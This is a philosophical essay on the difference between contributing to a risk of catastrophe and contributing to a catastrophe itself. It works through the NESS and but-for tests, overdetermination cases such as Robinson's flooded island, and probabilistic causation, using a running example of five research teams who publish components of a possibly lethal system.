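# Contributing to a Risk of Catastrophe and Contributing to the Catastrophe Itself

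## Contribution, difference-making and risk: the ideas needed

People can contribute to a disaster or to the risk of one. Moral philosophers and legal theorists have detailed accounts of contributing to a harm, based on cases such as pollution, in which many people each do a little and someone is killed or injured. When a feared disaster never happens, there is no death or injury for anyone to have contributed to. Yet the people who made it more likely still seem different from bystanders, and the puzzle is what, if anything, they contributed to.

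The distinction between contributing to a risk of catastrophe and contributing to the catastrophe itself arises whenever many people together produce something that might cause a catastrophe. Stating it properly requires a few terms from the theory of causation and from probability, which are easiest to learn through small examples.

### Fifty-one loads of waste

The most familiar way to connect a person with a harm is to ask whether the person made a difference. An act makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. If a speeding driver hits a cyclist, for example, we ask whether the cyclist would still have a broken leg but for the speeding. For most everyday harms, the test gives the expected answer.

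The difference-making test gives a stranger answer in a case from Barry and Øverland's *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people each shovel a load of garden waste into the water. The lake rises, the island floods and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, so Robinson would have drowned even without the load from Tom, one of the fifty-one. The same is true of each of the others. If only difference-makers count as contributors, none of the fifty-one contributed to Robinson's death, even though together they caused it.

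The case is called Robinson II because it sits between two easier ones. In Robinson I, Tom's load is necessary for the flood, so Robinson would be alive if Tom had left his waste in the garden. In Robinson III, Tom turns up with his shovel after Robinson has drowned. Tom clearly has a reason to hold back in Robinson I, but it is hard to see what reason he could have in Robinson III. Robinson II is difficult because Tom's load goes into the water that drowns Robinson but doesn't affect whether Robinson dies.

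An outcome is overdetermined when more than enough acts or conditions were present to bring it about, so that no single one was necessary.

One response is to accept the strange answer. In a passage that Barry and Øverland quote, the philosopher Frank Jackson holds that the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes. On that view, Tom gets rid of his waste and leaves nobody worse off. Barry and Øverland regard this scepticism as a powerful position and do not try to refute it, but they point out a difficulty. If someone could still save Robinson, but only by putting a heavy burden on the people with shovels, it seems permissible to put much more of that burden on Tom than on a passer-by who never went near the lake. The sceptic has trouble explaining why.

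The more people take part in causing a death, the harder it is to accept that none of them caused it. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines ten thousand strangers who each independently throw a rock at a man called Chen. All the rocks hit him at the same moment, and ten would have been enough to kill him. Katz is reluctant to say that none of the throwers caused the death, and it would be odd if adding nearly ten thousand unneeded throwers meant that nobody had caused it. He concludes that a person can causally contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it.

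### The NESS test

That conclusion needs a definition of contribution, and the best-known candidate comes from legal theory. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the central idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Richard Wright, an American law professor, revived and corrected it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

On Wright's definition, a condition contributed to an outcome if and only if it belonged to a set of conditions that all held beforehand, were together sufficient for the outcome, and would not have been sufficient without that condition.

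Tom's load and the loads of any thirty-nine others form a sufficient set, because forty loads are enough to flood the island. Without Tom's load, the set has only thirty-nine, which are not enough. His load is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and he is a NESS condition of Robinson's drowning. The same reasoning applies to each of the fifty-one people, and each belongs to about 37 billion such sets, since that is the number of ways to pick thirty-nine companions from the other fifty.

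The but-for test and the NESS test both involve taking Tom's load away. In the but-for test, we remove it from everything that actually happened and check whether Robinson still drowns, which he does. In the NESS test, we remove it from a smaller set and check whether that set would still have been enough. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that leaving a condition out of a set is not the same as supposing that it never existed, so the test does not require us to pretend that eleven people stayed at home. Their eleven loads were in the lake but are not members of the set under examination, and we need only check that they did not stop the other forty from working.

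The test also doesn't count everyone as a contributor. Suppose a woman whistled on the shore while the lake rose. Her whistling plus forty loads is a sufficient set, but the forty loads are sufficient without her whistling, so she fails clause (c).

Barry and Øverland apply the test to Tom in just this way and then reject it as an account of contribution. Their counterexample has Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a window. Bill's rock shatters it, and Ben's, a moment behind, sails through the gap without touching any glass. They count Ben as a NESS condition of the breaking, and since he obviously did not contribute to it, they conclude that being a NESS condition cannot be what contributing is. (Their own proposal looks instead to the probability that a person's act will be in the set that actually does the harm.)

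The objection depends on the claim that Ben passes the test, and on Wright and Puppe's reading he does not. They count a set of conditions as sufficient only if every condition required by the relevant causal law was actually met. In their example, a fire reaches a house that another fire has already burnt down, so the second fire lacks a required condition, a house to burn. Similarly, there was no intact window for Ben's rock to break. Read strictly, the test gives the right verdict on Ben, and also on Tom in Robinson III.

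The strict reading makes timing important. Barry and Øverland observe that if the fifty-one loads went into the lake one after another, a close enough look would probably show that the first forty flooded the island and the last eleven did nothing. Robinson II is a clean case of overdetermination only if the loads go in together. If they do, Barry and Øverland calculate that 40/51 of each person's waste, or about 78%, goes into flooding the island, and the rest is redundant.

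The test also runs into trouble when contributions differ greatly in size. Suppose instead that one neighbour tips in forty loads by himself and Tom adds one. The neighbour's waste is sufficient without Tom's. Wright thinks Tom still contributes, because the neighbour's contribution can truthfully be described as "at least thirty-nine loads", and Tom's load is then necessary to complete the set. Ingeborg Puppe, who arrived at much the same test independently in Germany, refuses to count a condition like Tom's when another condition was enough by itself. The test's two main defenders therefore disagree about very unequal contributions, though they agree about equal ones. In their own example, three people vote yes when two votes would have been enough, and each of the three votes is a cause.

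A non-superfluous part of bringing about an outcome is a contribution that helps produce it, even if the outcome would have happened without that contribution. NESS is one attempt to make this idea precise.

### Hazard, risk and a covered coin

The argument about Tom assumed throughout that Robinson drowned, since a set of conditions can only have been sufficient for something that happened. To discuss harms that might happen, we need the vocabulary of risk, but the word "risk" is used in too many senses.

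The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk". The word can mean an unwanted event, such as lung cancer; the cause of that event, such as smoking; or the event's probability, as in "the risk is 50%". Many risk analysts use it to mean the probability multiplied by the severity, so a one-in-a-thousand probability of an accident that would kill five hundred people is a risk of half a death. Decision theorists speak of "decisions under risk" when the probabilities are known.

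Here, a risk is the probability that a given harm will occur, judged from a stated body of evidence. A hazard is an existing state of affairs that could cause harm. Safety engineers have good reason to distinguish the two. A factory that stores flammable materials has a hazard. If the owners remove every ignition source and install sprinklers, the risk of a deadly fire falls, but the hazard remains, and an unforeseen chain of events could still start a fire. Replacing the materials with ones that do not burn removes the hazard itself.

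Risk imposition is exposing other people to a risk by one's action. A driver who takes a blind bend on the wrong side of the road imposes a risk on whoever may be coming the other way. If nobody is coming, the risk is a pure risk, meaning that the threatened harm never occurs. Kritika Maheshwari defines risk as the probability of a bad outcome and contrasts pure risking with impure risking, where the harm occurs. Philosophers disagree about whether a pure risk harms the people exposed to it.

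The word "probability" is also ambiguous. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates this with a coin. Before he tosses it, he asks for the probability of heads, and people happily say 50–50. Then he tosses it, takes a quick look, covers it up and asks again. People hesitate, then grudgingly say 50–50 again. They are right to hesitate, because the coin has landed and no randomness is left, only the ignorance of everyone who has not looked.

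Philosophers describe the change by distinguishing two kinds of probability. Objective chance is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Once the coin has landed on tails, the objective chance that it shows heads is zero. Evidential probability is how likely something is given the available evidence, whether or not the matter is already settled. For someone who can see only the back of Spiegelhalter's hand, the evidential probability of heads is still one half, and it would be reasonable to bet accordingly. Spiegelhalter has peeked, so on his evidence it is zero. The two figures are compatible because they are based on different evidence, so a claim about evidential probability is incomplete until it specifies whose evidence, or which evidence, it uses.

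Ordinary talk about risk does not always follow the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who comes across a grass snake and does not know whether it is poisonous. Since grass snakes have no poison, it is natural to say that there was never any risk of her being poisoned. On the evidential definition there was a risk, relative to what she knew. Both uses are acceptable, but switching between them causes confusion, because whether a person exposed anybody to a risk can depend entirely on which is meant.

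### The five teams

One example involves all of these ideas. Five research teams each hold one component of a powerful system, and any three components are enough to build it. All five teams publish at the same time. A builder from outside the teams uses all five publications to build the system, then switches it on. On the evidence available at the time, there was a 10% probability that the system had a hidden flaw that would kill everyone. It had no such flaw, and no catastrophe occurred.

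The first part of the story has the same structure as Robinson II. Any three of the five teams' components were enough for the system, so the builder would have gone without it only if at least three teams had held theirs back. So no single team made a difference to whether the system was built, or to whether the world faced that 10% risk. But each team belongs to six of the ten possible trios. Each trio was enough to get the system built, but no two of its members would have been enough on their own. Each team is therefore a NESS condition of the building of the system, just as each person with a shovel was a NESS condition of the drowning.

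The resemblance does not extend to the second part. When the builder reached for the switch, it was already settled that the system lacked the flaw. The 10% was an evidential probability. If the flaw was the only thing that could have killed anyone, the objective chance of catastrophe at that moment was zero. The system may never have been a hazard at all, and may have been more like the grass snake.

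In Robinson's case, the bad thing was clear and the only dispute was over who contributed to it. Here, each team's part is easy to identify, but everyone is alive. Did any of the five teams contribute to anything bad, and if so, what was it?

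## Why sufficient-set accounts find no contributors when nothing happens, and a first repair

By the NESS test, each of the five teams contributed to the building of the system. None of them contributed to a catastrophe, because there wasn't one. The argument for that verdict is short:

1. A person contributed to a catastrophe only if the person's act was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for it.
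2. If a set of actual conditions had been sufficient for a catastrophe, the catastrophe would have occurred.
3. No catastrophe occurred.
4. So no set of actual conditions was sufficient for one.
5. So nobody contributed to one.

Step 2 relies on Wright and Puppe's strict sense of "sufficient", which the NESS test needs. In everyday speech we often use a looser sense, in which a set could be sufficient for a harm that never happened. We might say that forty loads are "enough" to flood Robinson's island even if a neighbour opens a sluice that afternoon and the lake drains away. In the strict sense they are not sufficient, because the open sluice means that one of the required conditions is missing. If the test used the looser sense, Ben would again count as a contributor to the broken window.

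The loose sense wouldn't help with the five teams anyway. When the builder reached for the switch, there were five publications, a finished system and a builder who meant to turn it on. No combination of these was enough to kill anyone, even in the loose sense, because the system didn't have the flaw and couldn't kill without it. If the flaw had been there, any three publications together with the flaw and the builder's work would have formed a sufficient set, and every team would have contributed to everyone's death. So whether a team counts as a contributor depends on a fact about the system that no team knew.

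This problem is not specific to NESS. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) calls "cause" a success verb in claims about particular events: if Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer, then she got lung cancer. The but-for test also requires that the effect occurred. The conclusion in step 5 is true, but accepting it leaves little for the teams to have contributed to. They did contribute to building the system, but a system without the flaw harms nobody.

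### When the last step is a matter of chance

Now suppose the story involves real randomness instead of a hidden flaw. When the builder switches the system on, a component that responds to radioactive decay creates a 10% objective chance that everyone dies. Nothing about the world beforehand determines whether this will happen. Suppose that everyone does die.

NESS yields no contributors to this catastrophe, even though everyone died and the catastrophe is as real as Robinson's drowning. The test requires conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome, and there were none. Given the complete state of the world at the moment of switching on, there was still a 90% chance that everyone would live. If nothing determines an event, no set of earlier conditions is sufficient for it, so no act can be a necessary element of such a set.

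This gap is more serious than the one about harms that never happen, because here the verdict is plainly wrong. The standard reply comes from David Lewis, the American philosopher best known for analysing causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), he points out that many people believe the world is full of chance and still make ordinary causal claims. A theory that implies they are all mistaken is implausible on its face.

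Lewis proposes that one event depends causally on an earlier one if both occur and the chance of the later one would have been very much lower without the earlier one. "Very much lower" means lower by a large factor, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 10%. A cause is anything linked to its effect by one or more steps of such dependence.

Lewis's example is a bomb wired to a randomizer. A low setting makes an explosion unlikely. But if the bomb goes off, the person who wired it caused the explosion whatever the setting, because an explosion would have been far less likely without the wiring. Lewis mocks the opposing view, that a low enough setting rules out causation, by imagining someone who advises you to keep the dial below 0.17% so that you can't possibly cause an explosion.

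Suppose the explosion had an 88% chance with the wiring and would have had a 3% chance without it. A critic may object that the wiring is only probably the cause, since there is a 3% probability that the bomb would have gone off anyway. Lewis replies that the critic assumes a hidden fact about what would have happened without the wiring, and that there is no such fact if the chance is genuine. He concedes that the critic is right if the chance is what Lewis calls counterfeit, meaning that it only reflects our ignorance of details that were already settled.

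The original story of the five teams involves counterfeit chance in this sense. The system either had the flaw or lacked it, so Lewis's amendment makes no difference there. The amendment does close the gap for the version with radioactive decay, but only if everyone dies, because one event can depend on another only if both occur. If the bomb doesn't go off, the person who wired it caused no explosion.

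The amendment also brings back the problem about Tom. Lewis compares the chance of the outcome with and without a single act. If all five teams publish, removing any one leaves the chance of catastrophe at 10%. So no single team would pass his test as it stands, even if the catastrophe happened.

### How the two contributions come apart

People who contribute to a risk of harm often contribute to the harm too, but they can do the first without the second. Suppose two strangers each hide a bomb in a crowded station, and a randomizer gives each bomb a 10% chance of going off. Only one bomb ever goes off, and it kills people. Both bombers contributed to a risk of death, but only one contributed to any deaths.

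A person can also raise the risk of a harm and not contribute to it, even when the harm occurs. Ben did this, if nobody could be sure beforehand that Bill's rock would hit the window. In a clearer example from Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, two gunmen fire at a Ming vase, each with an independent 50% chance of hitting it. The second gunman's shot raises the vase's chance of shattering from 50% to 75%. The first gunman hits and the second misses, so the second does not break the vase.

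The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls such an act a "fizzler". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Billy and Suzy throw rocks at a bottle together. Billy's throw raises the bottle's chance of breaking from 50% to 95%, but his rock misses and Suzy's hits.

Not every shared risk can be divided up like this afterwards. Hitchcock compares two pairs of lottery players. Maria and Lucinda buy one ticket each and agree to split any prize. When Maria's ticket wins, there is a fact about whose dollar won the money. Desmond and James pool their dollars to buy two tickets in both their names. If one of those tickets wins, there is no fact about whose dollar paid for it.

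Some chancy outcomes resemble the jointly owned tickets. Hitchcock imagines two people who push a photon source at the same moment, each hard enough to turn it 30 degrees. A photon that a filter would certainly have blocked now has a 75% chance of passing through. If it passes, it would be silly to ask which push was responsible. When people jointly raise a single probability, everyone who contributed to the risk also contributed to the outcome, if it occurs. The vase case is different because there are two bullets, and we can trace each one.

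Hitchcock treats the vase example as a serious problem for theories that define causing as raising a probability, and he is not fully persuaded by any of the replies he discusses. If he is right, the example is also good evidence that contributing to a risk and contributing to the harm are different relations.

An act can also cause a harm that it made less likely. In the best-known example, originally due to Deborah Rosen, a golfer slices her drive badly, and the ball flies well wide of the hole, bounces off a tree and drops in. Suppose we add a greenkeeper kneeling beside the hole, and the rebounding ball hits his head. The slice caused the ball to hit him, even though it made that less likely.

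Hitchcock holds that causal claims are true or false relative to some alternative. The slice was less dangerous than a clean drive at the hole, but more dangerous than leaving the club in the bag. Compared with not swinging, the slice caused the injury, whereas compared with a clean drive, the ball hit the greenkeeper *despite* the slice. So the golfer did add to the risk on one natural comparison, and the case is less clear than it first seems.

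We get a better example by changing Suzy and Billy's arrangement. Billy, the more accurate thrower, now plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that he departs from this plan. The chance of a broken bottle is 81% if Suzy holds back and 54.5% if she throws. She throws and smashes it. Her throw lowered the risk to the bottle even compared with doing nothing, yet she broke it. A careful builder is in much the same position if they take over a dangerous project from a reckless builder and their system then kills people.

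### Barry and Øverland's repair

If contributing to a risk is separate from contributing to a harm, the five teams may have done something objectionable even though no harm occurred, but the objection can't be that they contributed to a harm. Barry and Øverland suggest one other basis for it. They reject NESS as a definition of contribution but keep the idea of a set of conditions that produces the harm, and they consider that set at an earlier time. On their view, the question is how likely Tom is, as he stands at the lake with his shovel, to end up in that set.

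They propose that the moral reason against an act gets stronger as the outcome gets worse, and as it becomes more probable that by acting the person will be an element of the set of actual conditions that brings the outcome about. If that probability is zero, there is no reason of this kind against the act, though there may be reasons of other kinds.

With forty loads needed and fifty-one people shovelling, Tom's probability is 40/51. The probability falls as more people shovel, from 40/40 with forty people to 40/41 with forty-one, and so on. It also falls if the crowd stays at fifty-one but the lake needs fewer loads, down to 1/51 when a single load is enough.

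These fractions depend on the loads going in one after another and on Tom not knowing his place in the queue. If everyone tips at the same time, all fifty-one contribute, so Tom's probability is 100%, and 40/51 is only the share of his load that has any effect.

Barry and Øverland's formula doesn't require the outcome to be certain, although they had in mind a flood that will happen whatever Tom does. A team deciding whether to publish has some probability of ending up in a set that brings about a catastrophe, so on this account it has a reason not to publish. The team had that reason when it made the decision, even if the system later turns out to be harmless, which makes the proposal a natural first repair.

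Barry and Øverland think this reason is weaker than the reason against imposing an ordinary risk at the same odds. Suppose one person pulls the trigger of a 51-chamber revolver in a game of Russian roulette, and another is one of fifty-one people who tip waste into a lake that needs only one load to flood. Each person has a 1/51 probability of being among those who kill someone, but only the person with the revolver might make the difference between somebody's living and dying.

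Because the reason is weaker, other considerations can outweigh it more easily. Tom may tip his load in Robinson II if that is the only way to save another person's life, but he may not do so in Robinson I, where Robinson would otherwise live. The weaker reason still matters, and Barry and Øverland think it would be wrong for Tom to tip the load merely to help Alice tidy her garden, even if fifteen loads were enough and his probability of membership were only 15/51, or about 29%.

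They also doubt that sharing the work with many others reduces anyone's responsibility. If it takes all fifty-one loads to drown Robinson and everyone knows this, they aren't sure that each person is less to blame than someone who drowned him alone. On this view, a research team could not excuse itself by pointing out that the builder also needed two other components.

### The chance of tipping the balance

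A simpler way to give Tom a reason is to return to difference-making and add uncertainty. Shelly Kagan argued for this in 2011, and Peter Singer had used the same argument and example in 1980. Barry and Øverland set it out to contrast it with their own proposal.

Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of twenty-five. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises and kills, but every twenty-fifth purchase triggers an order for twenty-five more. A customer who doesn't know where she stands in the count has a 1/25 chance of triggering the order, so on average her purchase leads to one more chicken being raised and killed. Kagan concludes that people have reason to avoid such acts because each act *might* be the one that triggers the harm.

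Barry and Øverland accept that this reasoning often works when people don't know how many others are acting. It fails for Tom in Robinson II, because he knows that there are more than enough loads without his. His chance of triggering the flood is zero, so the expected harm of his act is also zero and gives him no reason to refrain. Kagan himself concedes that when the number of purchases is not a multiple of twenty-five, no customer's purchase made a difference.

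Other critics think the argument can fail even when people are uncertain. The philosopher Julia Nefsky has objected that Kagan can't guarantee his conclusion, because the chance of being the trigger can be so small that the benefits of acting outweigh the risk. Mark Budolfson adds that buffers in supply chains are a reason to expect small chances. Someone who knew about these buffers could be confident that sales were nowhere near a level that would change an order. The average of one chicken per purchase would then be a poor guide to the effect of any particular purchase.

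The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), which defends the expected-value argument, replies that Budolfson's customer needs to know more than real customers do. She can be sure of being far from a threshold only if total demand is stable or predictable. If a social movement is urging people to eat less meat, someone persuaded by its arguments should expect that others might be too, and she can't tell how many.

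Nefsky also raises an objection based on cases in which each act certainly makes a tiny difference. A thousand torturers each increase one victim's pain by a fifth of a barely perceptible amount, and each gets a pleasant back massage in return. Weighing consequences seems to make every torturer's act acceptable. The reply in the blog post is that whether the acts are acceptable depends on how long the pain lasts and how badly off the victim already is. If a thousand massages do outweigh the total pain, the example raises a familiar question about trading one person's suffering against many small pleasures, and has little to do with whether individual acts are effective.

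In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (2024), Nye, Youngman and Williams defend the general view behind Kagan's argument, which is that the strength of our reasons to contribute to a joint effort is proportional to the expected benefits of contributing. They count the harms of an act as benefits of refraining from it. A vote in an arbitrary state in an American presidential election may have a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. That chance can still be worth an hour in a queue if the better candidate would do enough good for enough people.

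The complaint about tiny chances is much weaker for catastrophes, since even a very small chance of killing everyone is dreadful. Budolfson's point about buffers still matters, because the five teams also have a buffer. The builder can spare two of the five components.

### Three figures for one publication

To see how much the buffer matters, suppose each team decides separately and each of the other teams will publish with probability 0.8. The components come out in random order. The builder starts work as soon as three are available, ignores any that arrive later, and is certain to finish the system and switch it on. As before, there is a 10% probability of a flaw that would kill everyone, regardless of which teams publish.

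One team is deciding whether to publish. What happens if it does depends on how many of the other four publish too.

| Other teams that publish | Probability | Is this team decisive for the system? | Chance that it is one of the three the builder uses | Is it in some set of three published components? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2.7% | No system | No system | No |
| 2 | 15.4% | Yes | 100% | Yes |
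| 3 | 41.0% | No | 75% | Yes |
| 4 | 41.0% | No | 60% | Yes |
| **Overall, for the system** | | **15.4%** | **70.7%** | **97.3%** |
| **Overall, for a catastrophe** | | **1.5%** | **7.1%** | **9.7%** |

The team is decisive only if exactly two others publish. There are six ways to choose those two, so the probability is 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or 15.4%. Multiplying by the 10% probability of a flaw gives a 1.5% chance of being decisive for a catastrophe. Publishing raises the probability that everyone dies by the same amount, from 8.2% to 9.7%.

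The team's chance of being one of the first three publishers of a system that kills everyone is much higher. If three others publish, the team has a three in four chance of being among the first three, and if all four do, it has a three in five chance. Weighting these chances by the probability of each case and adding the probability that the team is decisive gives 70.7%. Accounting for the probability of the flaw lowers this to 7.1%.

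The 9.7% figure doesn't account for the order of events. If at least two others publish, the team's component and two of theirs would have been enough for the system, even if the builder had finished before the team's component came out.

Kagan's argument uses the 1.5%, because it counts only the chance of making a difference. With eight billion people alive, a 1.5% chance of causing everyone's death amounts to about 120 million expected deaths, which is more than enough to give the team a reason. Barry and Øverland's proposal uses the 7.1%, because they care about membership in the set that actually does the damage. The 7.1% includes many cases in which everyone would have died anyway, so it doesn't mean the risk is nearly five times as large, and Barry and Øverland give it less weight.

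On the loose reading of the NESS test, Ben counts as a cause of the broken window. A fourth publisher is in Ben's position, so this reading gives the 9.7% figure. On the strict reading, a component that appears after the builder has finished is not part of any sufficient set, and the figure drops to 7.1%. If all the components appeared at the same time and the builder used every one, as in the original story, the strict reading would also give 9.7%.

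The gap between being decisive and being involved widens as the other teams become more predictable. If all four other teams are certain to publish, the team's chance of being decisive is zero, but its chance of being among the first three publishers of a deadly system is still 6%, and its chance of belonging to some sufficient set is 10%. Kagan's argument then gives the team no reason to hold back, just as it gives Tom none, while Barry and Øverland's argument still gives the team a reason.

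Nye and colleagues would count that against Barry and Øverland. They describe a rescuer with one dart of antidote and two poisoned people. The first person needs one dart, which another rescuer has just fired. The second needs two, and only one is on the way. A dart fired at the first person would arrive in time to be sufficient for saving her, but she will live regardless, so the rescuer should clearly fire at the second. They argue that if belonging to a sufficient set were what gave us strong reasons, the rescuer should fire at the first instead.

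The example is convincing about where to send help, but less convincing as an argument that a superfluous killer has no reason to stop, since a wasted dart wrongs nobody. Nye and colleagues limit their claim to what we should do. They allow that when we judge in hindsight how responsible someone was, our intuitions may be torn between making a difference to an outcome and helping to produce it.

Nefsky's own view offers some support for the middle figure. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she argues that an act must have some bearing on the outcome to give the kind of reason at issue, but need not make the difference by itself. As Nye and colleagues report her test, an act can help to bring about an outcome if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to occur partly because too few people act in that way. A vote for a candidate with even odds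 thus has a 50% chance of helping to elect her. By the same test, a team can help to build the system by publishing before the builder has three components, but not after.

### When the system turns out to be harmless

All three figures describe the team's situation before anyone knows whether the system has the flaw. Suppose the builder switches it on, everyone lives, and engineers later confirm that the flaw was never there. The team's probability of having helped to kill everyone is now zero on any of these accounts. The team still acted against a reason it had not to publish. But the question was what it contributed to, and having had a chance of contributing to something is not the same as having contributed to it.

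Barry and Øverland discuss the aftermath only of a flood that has happened. Those whose loads drowned Robinson owe compensation first. If nobody can tell whose loads those were, everyone who tipped one should normally share the cost equally. They argue that it is fair to charge people who may have done no harm, because all of them did wrong by "taking a risk of becoming an element in the actual set". By the same reasoning, the lucky teams presumably did wrong too, but their wrong was to risk a contribution that none of them ended up making, and they have no victim to compensate.

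One could try to repair these accounts by appealing to a group that might have existed. Perhaps each team belonged to the possible group whose members would have killed everyone if the system had been flawed. The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren hold a similar view about reasons for action. They think a person can have a reason not to take part in a merely possible group that does harm.

Nefsky objects that this proves far too much. Whenever she walks down a quiet street, she belongs to a merely possible group in which the whole city takes that street at once and people are crushed in the stampede, but that gives her no reason to stay indoors. She suggests that a better version of the view would appeal to the possibility that by acting one *will* become part of a group that does harm.

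This makes the view similar to Barry and Øverland's, with the same gap. Before the switch went on, each team might have been about to join a group that killed everyone. Once we know that the system had no flaw, we know there was no such group, just as there was no crowd on Nefsky's street.

To see the gap, suppose four teams publish their components and a fifth tries to, but a server fault destroys its file, so the builder makes the system from the other four components. On the evidence each team had when it acted, all five took the same chance of becoming one of the causes of a catastrophe. Barry and Øverland's proposal therefore implies that all five had the same reason not to publish. Yet only four of them supplied parts for a system that, on the evidence at the time, had a 10% probability of killing everyone.

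## The raised probability as the thing contributed to

The four teams that supplied parts for the system in the last story did not contribute to a catastrophe. But if fewer than three components had been released, the probability that everyone would die would have been zero rather than 10%. So perhaps the teams contributed to that 10% probability.

To state this idea precisely, we can keep the sufficient-set test and change the effect:

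> An act contributed to a risk of at least *r* if and only if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the probability of catastrophe to be at least *r*.

This test adapts Wright's definition of contribution, which doesn't mention probabilities. As Barry and Øverland quote it, his definition covers any "specific consequence", so consequences other than death or injury could qualify. The adaptation depends on whether the level of a probability can be a consequence at all, which is harder to settle.

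In the original story, all five teams publish. Let *r* be 10%. Any three publications, together with the builder's skill and intentions, are sufficient for a probability of at least 10%, but two are not enough for any risk. Each team therefore passes the test, although nobody was harmed and no single team made a difference to the 10%.

The earlier argument concluded that there were no contributors because no catastrophe occurred. The absence of a catastrophe does not rule out contributors here, because the effect is now the 10% probability, which did exist.

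Unlike Barry and Øverland's proposal, the test can also separate the four teams from the fifth in the story with the server fault. Each of the four publications belongs to three sufficient trios, while the fifth team's component belongs to none because it was never published.

"Sufficient" has to be as strict here as it was before. A set is sufficient for a probability of at least *r* only if the probability stays that high when we add the rest of the evidence. If the builder's laboratory had a cut-off device that was certain to stop a flawed system before it hurt anyone, the teams did not contribute to any risk. The device has the same role as the open sluice in Robinson's lake.

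### When each team makes a difference to the risk

The ordinary difference-making test is often enough to identify contributors to a risk, without sufficient sets. Suppose ten teams each run an experiment with an independent 1% probability of causing a catastrophe. The probability that all ten go safely is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.44%, so the total risk is 9.56%. With nine experiments it would be 8.65%. Each team adds about 0.9 percentage points, so all ten contribute to the risk.

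The ten differences add up to about 9.14 points, slightly less than the total risk of 9.56%. The 9.14% is the probability that exactly one experiment goes wrong, in which case everyone would have lived if that team had held back. The remainder is the probability that two or more go wrong, in which case no single team's restraint would have helped. As more teams join, these cases make up a larger share of the total risk. With five hundred such experiments, the risk is 99.3%, and each team adds less than 0.01 points.

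Overdetermination returns when the risk has a threshold, as it does for the five teams, or when it has levelled off. Suppose Robinson builds a dyke around his island, and each load of waste raises the probability that the dyke will burst by a quarter of a percentage point until, after forty loads, the water reaches an overflow channel and stops rising. With fifty-one loads the risk is 10%, and it would still be 10% if Tom had stayed at home.

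An agent may also make no difference to a risk because someone else would have created it anyway. Say a laboratory runs an experiment with a 1% probability of catastrophe, and a rival would otherwise have run the same experiment the next day. The first laboratory made no difference to the risk, but its experiment was sufficient for the 1%, and nothing else it did would have been. The rival doesn't pass the test if we follow Wright and Puppe in requiring that every step of the causal process actually took place, because its plan would have led to an experiment only if the first laboratory had held back.

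| Case | Risk as things were | Risk if one contributor had held back | Most that one act adds to any group of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent experiments | 9.6% | 8.6% | 1 point |
| Five teams, three components needed | 10% | 10% | 10 points |
| Fifty-one loads, overflow at forty | 10% | 10% | 0.25 points |
| One experiment, with a rival waiting | 1% | 1% | 1 point |

### What theories of actual causation supply

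Philosophers call it "actual causation" when one particular event caused another. Much of the recent work on it uses models made up of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews the model-based definition that he and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome depends on it once we hold some of the other variables at suitable values. If we hold two of the five teams at "does not publish", whether the system gets built depends on each of the remaining three. So under this definition, as under NESS, every team helped cause the system to be built.

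In that definition, something either is a cause or is not. Halpern and Hana Chockler extended it to degrees of responsibility, which depend on how much else would have to change before the act became decisive. Two other teams would have to hold back before any one team was decisive, so on their measure each team has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the system.

Halpern and Pearl designed their definition for a world without chance. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, replaces dependence with probability-raising. In his main example, two Mafia bosses, Corleone and Barzini, each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's man, Sonny, gets there first. He has a 90% chance of shooting, but if he shoots, he has only a 50% chance of killing the chief. Barzini's man, Turk, gets an opportunity only if Sonny doesn't shoot. In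 that case, Turk has a 90% chance of shooting and, if he shoots, a 90% chance of killing the chief. Sonny does shoot and kills the chief, so Turk never fires.

The chief's chance of dying was 53.1% with both orders in force. Without Corleone's order it would have been 81%, because the chief would have faced the better gunman. Without Barzini's order it would have been 45%. So Corleone's order lowered the chance of the death he caused, while Barzini's order raised that chance without causing the death.

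Fenton-Glynn gets these verdicts by holding fixed the fact that Turk doesn't shoot. Given that fact, Corleone's order raises the chance of death from about zero to about 45%. Barzini's order can raise the chance only by getting Turk to shoot, which didn't happen, so it doesn't qualify as a cause.

Fenton-Glynn's analysis also handles the version of the five-team story with radioactive decay, in which no single team passes Lewis's test even if everyone dies. We may suppose that two of the other teams hold back, and each remaining team's publication then raises the chance from zero to 10%. If everyone dies, all five teams are causes on this analysis.

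But his first condition is that both the cause and the effect actually occurred, so on his analysis a catastrophe that didn't happen has no causes. A rival extension, *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths* (2022), allows "soft" interventions, which set a probability distribution for a variable rather than a single value. That makes it easier to think of an act as setting a risk, but the paper's account is also one of actual causation.

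A better-known causal relation doesn't require the harm to happen. Sober and Papineau describe a probabilistic theory in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, in which smoking is a positive causal factor for heart attacks among American adults if it raises each person's chance of having one. A more modest version requires only that it raises somebody's chance and lowers nobody's. Smoking can raise a person's chance even if that person never has a heart attack. But this relation concerns a habit and a population, so it doesn't identify which of several particular acts raised a chance when no single act was necessary. The sufficient-set test for probability levels is meant to do that.
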